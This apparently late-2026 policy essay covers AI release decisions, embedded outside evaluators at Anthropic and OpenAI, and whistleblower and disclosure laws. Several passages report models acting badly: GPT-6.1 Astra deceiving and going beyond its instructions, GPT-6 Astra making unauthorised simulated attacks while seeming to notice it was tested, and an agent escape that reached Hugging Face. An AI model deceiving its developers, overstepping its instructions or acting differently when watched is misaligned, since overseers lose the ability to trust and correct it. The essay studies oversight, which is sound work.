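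The power to stop a release is of little use if the company's own tests miss the problem. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra. In an OpenAI test made up of very hard hacking tasks, the previous model had tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But on 28 September Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, though it often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation.

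On the same day, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Jain explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The news came out the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

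OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best public evidence that a safety finding can stop a release at a frontier AI developer. But the commercial cost was limited. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new flagship to sell. OpenAI planned to reuse the same underlying model, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. It does not appear to have disclosed who decided to cancel the release. If Altman agreed with the safety staff at once, we can't tell from this case what would have happened if he had disagreed.

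Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI made the right decision, but that no private company should make such a decision alone, partly because competitors may push ahead while a cautious company waits.

OpenAI has also begun to shift the burden of proof. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the cancellation became public, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run. Under rules like these, a failed or missing test stops work by default, so safety staff don't have to persuade anyone to delay a launch. In November, the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing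 releases.

But OpenAI's leaders can change the requirements. In its 2025 framework, the company said it expected to update its rules before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting them, eleven days after saying that Astra might already have reached that level.

### Safety staff inside product teams

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July merger by telling staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Specialists who work beside the people training a model can notice a fault months before a final review, when it is easier to fix. Colleagues can also file warnings with a central team and then forget them. If executives did set aside the two employees' warning about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, the previous arrangement did not have a strong record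 either.

Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product. This matters most when a fault is still unfixed close to launch, because a specialist may have to oppose the manager who sets their pay. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, two months after the merger, is some evidence for Chen's view. But it is only one case, and it came after a public breach that made caution much easier to defend.

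NASA's technical authority suggests that safety staff can work closely with a project and still be independent of it. Its engineers work with the programme and see problems early, but people outside the programme appoint them, pay them and hear their appeals. An AI company could place safety specialists in product teams and have them answer to a head of safety who reports to the board and can block a launch. OpenAI's specialists report to a head of safety, but she works within the research organization, and the chief executive makes the final decision.

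## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, with access to its staff and systems, but answers to a different employer. A head of safety, even one who reports to the board, works for the company and can lose the job over one unwelcome decision. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026.

Once an outside evaluator knows about a finding, the company cannot suppress it by deleting a file or reassigning a researcher. The evaluator's pay and promotion also don't depend on the product's release. Trial monitoring boards give drug research the same two protections.

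How much an outside evaluator helps depends on both what it can see and what it can publish. Suppose, for illustration, that a company would disclose 40% of serious faults on its own. If an evaluator would learn of 50% of faults and could publish 80% of what it learned, the public would hear of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 64% of them. If the evaluator had narrower access and learned of only 20%, the figure would fall to about 50%, and even an unlimited right to publish would raise it only to 52%. The benefit would be smaller still if the company steered the evaluator away from the faults it least wanted to disclose.

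### Resident inspectors at banks and nuclear plants

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in a September 2026 essay and cited bank supervision as a precedent. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency station teams of examiners at the largest banks. A bank cannot choose its examiners, dismiss them or deny them access to its records, but their reports are confidential, so the public seldom learns what they find.

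The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Its rules give inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid plant staff from telling one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The agency normally publishes the inspection reports.

Inspectors who work on site can still miss problems. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost at least $6.2 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left important figures out of its reports to the agency. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep into the reactor's lid, although resident inspectors had been there throughout. Nuclear Regulatory Commission headquarters had also let the plant run past the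 date by which the commission's own staff wanted it inspected. The commission's inspector general later concluded that it had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would order a shutdown, much the same burden that Thiokol's engineers had faced.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity makes inspectors lenient. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its supervision of banks. The people he interviewed said its supervisors deferred too much to banks, and one said that "capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, had set in within three weeks. Moving examiners every few years would not prevent capture that happens that fast.

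In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 inspections of factory working conditions and found that inspectors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Some of those factories may have improved, and the inspectors only visited, so the study is only indirect evidence about evaluators who work inside a company.

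Whom an inspector answers to may matter more than how long they stay. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Because the schedule was fixed, it is unlikely that federal supervisors examined the banks when they were in worse condition. State agencies depend more on fees from the banks they supervise and care more about the local economy.

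Regulators still try to keep inspectors from growing too close to the companies they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has generally moved resident inspectors to a new site after at most seven years. Federal law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before they can work for a bank they recently supervised.

An inspector with legal powers may still lack the support of their employer. In 2012, the New York Federal Reserve dismissed Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs, after she concluded that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed said it dismissed her for poor performance, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

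### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with the nonprofit METR on 15 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gave six METR staff computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions. METR can tell the public what it found but cannot order the company to do anything, which is roughly the opposite of a bank examiner's powers.

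Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the group takes no payment for this work but accepts free access to developers' models, which it also uses for research and engineering. Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

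### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' inner workings. The table compares the terms of these agreements with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and host | Subject and length | What it may see | Limits on what it publishes |
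|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments; six staff, no fixed end announced | Close to what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers; six staff, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Redactions of confidential information; staff remarks need confirmation |
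| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training; second assessment planned | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Redactions and delays at OpenAI's request |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A few models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
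| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' inner workings | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches them, they must inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They also cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

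A confirmation rule is a sensible protection against rumour. Having to inform OpenAI is harder to defend, because it prevents employees from warning an evaluator in confidence. Few would try anyway so soon after OpenAI dismissed three researchers, two of whom had dealt with METR.

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. Transluce has a similar right and will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how any refusals affected its conclusions.

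Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the other terms. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but not for the work. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a release. That committee will also receive the full, unredacted report. This may prove to be the most useful term, because it gives the committee a source of information other than the company.

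The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. Seven weeks before its own pilot, Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. It cited the Hugging Face attack as a danger that tests on a finished model could not have caught. If Transluce found such a danger in an unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

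OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for cooling-off periods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and a "responsible disclosure" period before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's earlier principles for outside assessment, published in September, give developers time to fix a problem before an assessor reveals it. Security researchers accept similar delays, but new AI models come out so often that even a short delay could hold back a warning until after the launch it concerned.

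Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than inspection, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The possibility of a future sale gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

### Altman's pledge

On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers told NPR that the pilots fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that evaluators need employees to point out what they have missed.

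OpenAI said it sets each assessor's access by what the evaluation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said this included some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company added that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce plan to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

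The pilots offer less than Altman promised, though starting small is reasonable for a first attempt, particularly at a company that suspected its own staff of leaking model designs. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Anthropic had given METR much wider access a month earlier, so OpenAI cannot easily argue that nobody knew how to do it. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily. But he points out that the company presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

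The terms are still better than those of a few months earlier. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR (2026) disclosed this requirement at the top of the report.

### What METR published about Anthropic

METR has published several findings that were awkward for Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of an Anthropic Risk Report on the danger of models automating AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR also reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal security and monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses.

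METR published the most important result on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after its staff had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused most of the increase. Faisal (2026) adds in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that METR saw a substantial risk that the pace would rise further.

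The report also allowed readers to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement left out the uncertainty Anthropic had recorded privately, although the statement was not false and Anthropic privately thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public learned of the omission only because an outsider had read both versions.

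Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the report, which is much broader than the "narrow" redactions in the October announcement. The assessment began in August, so it may not have followed the October terms throughout.

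METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards this way. In her view, the study of how people might lose control of AI is still young, and companies do not yet make standard claims that an auditor could simply verify.

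The November finding is good evidence that Anthropic will let METR publish something uncomfortable, but weaker evidence that it would do the same for a finding that meant losing a product. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and Amodei had argued publicly since September that AI development was moving too fast. A report that AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research supported his case.

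### What the companies still control

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this matters. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. Most of the AI evaluators also have different motives from a commercial auditor looking for fees, but an evaluator still needs the company to invite it back.

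In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR received $10 million through a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. These are fair objections to comparing METR with a bank regulator, but the claim that METR could never be a meaningful check is too strong, given what METR published less than two months later.

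An AI company can also end the arrangement or refuse to start one. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. An evaluator that loses access can protest publicly, whereas a nuclear operator that shut out a resident inspector would break federal rules.

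The company also keeps the records on its own systems, so an evaluator who leaves can remember a finding but may not be able to prove it. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), writing for Anthropic on 4 December, refused because the missing material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason to keep the material from the public, not from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

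## Whistleblower and disclosure law

An AI company can rewrite its reporting policy or end its agreement with an evaluator, but it cannot opt out of a law. Whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger, and disclosure laws require the company to report it. Most American whistleblower laws for private employees cover only reports of illegal conduct. This leaves a large gap, because many of the dangers that AI staff worry about don't involve breaking the law.

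Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with the Hugging Face attack. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have prohibited the company from firing that person, since nothing illegal had happened yet.

Federal employees have broader protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers them when they disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no one has broken a rule. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that a shortage of officers was making a busy road near the capital more dangerous. The government dismissed her the next year. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the law covered her warning about the road, and she got her job back in 2011, more than six years after her dismissal. Her case shows that the law can protect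 a warning about a lawful danger, even one given to a journalist.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue is above $500 million.

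The law's whistleblower rules protect only a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models or builds products may not qualify, and a contractor does not. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's disclosure rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk".

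The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that led any number of distressed teenagers to harm themselves would probably meet none of these conditions.

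A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to block such a report. That rule would have voided OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements only where they blocked reports to those recipients. The definition of a covered employee also does not mention former staff.

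Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send each person who reports a concern a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, other than those accused in them. The monthly update is more than OpenAI promises for safety concerns in its policy.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The criticism about eligibility is fair, but "illusion" goes too far, because an employee who qualifies gets strong help in court. She need only show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This removes much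 of the difficulty of proving motive, because the company holds the personnel records and now has to produce them. A judge can also order the company to keep her on during the case, and must consider the effect on other employees who might speak up.

The disclosure rules in SB 53 may prove more useful than the whistleblower rules. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally.

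A large developer is now legally required to follow its framework, so it breaks the law if it skips a test the framework requires. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which is older than SB 53, protects any employee who reports a breach of law to a manager or a government agency. It therefore protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports a skipped test, even though SB 53 does not cover her if she reports a danger that the framework missed.

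Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face, with no known deaths or injuries and no billion-dollar loss, would probably count only if the agents had deceived their own developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

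Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the disclosure rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even for a company that barely qualifies as large, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports from covered employees, which should give the first public evidence of whether anyone uses the law.

### New York's two laws

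New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules under it. The law firm Davis Polk notes that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections from the final version.

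The missing protections matter less in New York than they would elsewhere. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is not specific to AI, protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They need not show that anyone broke a rule. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. An AI researcher in Manhattan may therefore have better protection than one doing the same job in San Francisco, where most of the frontier developers are.

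### The EU Directive and the AI Act

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It also protects contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who help someone else report. Organizations with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Employees may also report directly to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool.

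The Directive, like most American law, requires a breach, but the AI Act may narrow the gap this leaves. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a category that includes serious, large-scale harm to public health or safety. Leaving such a risk untreated may therefore be a breach, even if the developer followed its own framework exactly. The Directive also covers acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it, and the employee needs only reasonable grounds for her belief.

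If an engineer in Dublin or Paris suffers harm after reporting, European law requires her employer to prove that it had other good reasons for its actions. She does not have to show that her report contributed. This protection is stronger than anything in SB 53. An engineer in San Francisco could also report to the AI Office, but she would probably find it hard to use a European law to reverse an American dismissal.

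### Proposals in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give private AI workers something close to the federal employees' standard. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, leads the bill with Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Coons's office, lists reinstatement, back pay and compensation for damages as remedies.

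*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but objects most strongly to a phrase that protects a report of danger only where the company has "failed to appropriately respond". The employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and the company could point to almost any action as a response. The clause sensibly gives the company a chance to fix a fault before outsiders hear of it. Read literally, however, it could leave an employee unprotected when she first tells her manager, because the company has not yet had time to respond.

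The bill also leaves unclear whether the double back pay it offers includes shares an employee has not yet earned, and Gitau and colleagues point out that courts disagree on this. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57% is equity. If equity makes up half and a court doubles only the salary, an engineer out of work for a year would be awarded about $557,000, the same as she would have earned by keeping quiet. If the court counts the equity too, she gets twice as much. The bill also does nothing for foreign employees whose right to stay in the country depends on the employer's sponsorship, which a company can end by dismissing them.

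The bill has broad support but has moved slowly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups backing the bill, addressed to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over it. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

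By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step that would let the Senate combine the bill with a measure to keep the government open after 11 December. Negotiators had not settled the text (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*), so it was still uncertain whether the AI amendment would survive. If it doesn't, its sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress in January.

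Congress could also weaken existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a broad enough version of the draft could suspend California's rules and, depending on its wording, might also suspend the whistleblower protections.

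### A danger that breaks no rule

A tester at a large AI developer might find that an unreleased model can break into hospital computers, and believe that one attack could kill twenty people. The company may have followed its framework, made no false statements, and had no incident to report. Her legal protection would then depend on where she works and whom she tells.

| Law | Her manager | A regulator | An outside evaluator | A journalist |
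|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | No |
| New York's Labor Law | Yes | Yes, normally after trying to tell the company | No | No |
| EU Directive | If she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | On the same condition | Not clearly | On the same condition, and then only in limited circumstances |
| Federal bill (not yet law) | If the company failed to respond appropriately | On the same condition | No | No |

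In California, she has no protection because twenty deaths fall below the threshold. SB 53 would protect her for telling her manager, the attorney general or a federal authority if she reasonably expected sixty deaths and the model could carry out the attack without human supervision. Nobody can forecast the death toll of a hypothetical cyberattack that precisely. Two careful testers could easily differ by a factor of three, so their estimates are a poor basis for deciding which of them the company may fire.

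The EU has the most developed rules for going to a journalist. An employee who goes public keeps her protection if she has already reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, if she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to an authority would probably bring retaliation or achieve nothing. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt similar conditions and describe protection for going straight to the public as unprecedented in the United States. That is true of the main laws for private employees, but Chambers, a federal employee, won her case after speaking to a newspaper.

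None of the four laws clearly protects a report to an outside evaluator, so they probably would not have protected OpenAI's dismissed researchers for their contacts with METR and Redwood. An evaluator may understand a technical warning better than a state attorney general's office, and during an embedded assessment it already handles some of the company's secrets. A company could solve part of the problem by letting an evaluator run its reporting channel, which the Directive allows.

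If an employee of an evaluator such as METR learned that a developer had misreported its test results, the federal bill would not protect that person from the developer, because the developer is not their employer. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

### What happens to people who report

Nobody has tested whether AI whistleblower laws bring out warnings, because the laws are too new. Most of the evidence on whistleblower laws concerns financial fraud, which differs from AI safety problems because it is illegal by definition and leaves traces in the accounts.

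In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Among the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. The sample includes only frauds that somebody exposed, so it omits employees who kept quiet about frauds that were never detected. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the same economists estimated that about two-thirds of frauds go undetected.

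Laws against retaliation have often failed to protect whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let employees of listed companies complain to the Labor Department if they were punished for reporting fraud. Richard Moberly found in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) that in the first three years only 3.6% of employees won at the investigation stage, and 6.5% won on appeal to a judge. Some complaints were surely weak, and these figures leave out settlements, which are far more common than wins. But Gitau and colleagues note that the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress changed the law's wording in 2010. California's definition of a covered employee is open to the same kind of dispute.

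For the engineer in the earlier example, telling her manager had an expected cost of $60,000 and an expected good of $40,000. If the law restored her whole loss in 3.6% of retaliation cases, her expected cost would fall only to about $57,800. She would report only if the law did so in more than a third of cases. A law might also deter the company from retaliating, but companies have little to fear from claims that seldom succeed.

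Some evidence suggests that people report safety problems more readily when losing their job would cost them less. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that complaints about workplace safety rose when states increased unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from dismissal but have no obvious direct effect on how dangerous a workplace is. Workplace safety is closer to the AI case than fraud is, though unemployment benefits would mean little to an engineer who stands to lose shares worth a million dollars.

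### Paying for information

Rewards seem to work better than protection alone. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Such claims are most common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% of those in other industries. Health-care fraud may be easier for staff to notice, so the gap may not be due to rewards alone.

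Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has let the SEC pay tipsters 10 to 30% of penalties above $1 million. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, 2022) compares companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies that already faced similar ones under state law because state pension funds held their shares. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22% in the first group relative to the second. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but this is fairly good evidence that rewards deter wrongdoing as well as expose it.

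A reward with an expected value above $20,000 would make reporting worthwhile for the engineer. SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation. A tenth of that is $100,000, so she would need a better than one-in-five chance of collecting it. If the fine were $100 million, she would need a chance only slightly better than one in 500. SB 53 offers no rewards, and the effect of a proposal before New York's city council to share fines with AI whistleblowers would depend heavily on the size of the fines.

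A reward of this kind also depends on a fine, so a whistleblower gets nothing if the company has broken no law. American law avoids this problem for cars by requiring manufacturers to tell the regulator when they find a safety defect, which makes hiding a dangerous part illegal even if no rule forbids the part itself. In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told the regulator that the company was handling engine defects badly. Hyundai fired him, accusing him of leaking trade secrets. The regulator later fined Hyundai and its affiliate Kia, and in 2021 it paid Kim more than $24 million. If AI developers had a similar duty to disclose any serious danger they discover, without SB 53's threshold of 50 victims, whistleblowers could be protected and rewarded for reporting the concealment of many dangers that break no law themselves.

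### Leaks, false claims and secrecy

AI companies have good reason to worry about leaks. An employee who reports that a model can help design a pathogen may have to describe how, and a warning about unreadable reasoning may reveal how the company builds its models. SB 53 addresses this concern by limiting who can receive a report, exempting reports from public-records requests, and requiring officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing one on. These safeguards largely resolve the problem for reports to government, but not for disclosures to journalists, since a newspaper cannot take back a dangerous detail. This is the best argument for making publication a last resort.

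A dishonest employee could also use the law, by raising a vague safety concern when she expects to lose her job for poor work. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring reasonable cause and letting a company discipline someone for unrelated conduct, and the Directive does so by requiring penalties for knowingly false reports. Gitau and colleagues propose presuming retaliation whenever a company acts against someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise. This would make the problem somewhat worse, but the extra burden would be small. In the earlier example, where 200 people raise concerns in a year, the company would have to explain the one or two innocent dismissals that fell within the 90 days.

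Rewards attract more low-quality tips. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and paid awards to 47 individuals. An agency handling AI reports would need enough technical staff to identify the sound ones, and the California attorney general's office may not have that staff.

The hardest objection to answer is that these laws may make companies more secretive. If any employee can report a document, managers have a reason to write less down and tell fewer people, much as staff at GM avoided taking notes. Disclosure duties also give companies a reason to promise less, since a large developer in California can be fined for breaking its own framework.

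SB 53 only partly limits this. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it drops a commitment. A developer that redacts a required document must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. But the law lets developers set their own thresholds and choose their own tests, and employees can't report results from tests the company chose not to run.
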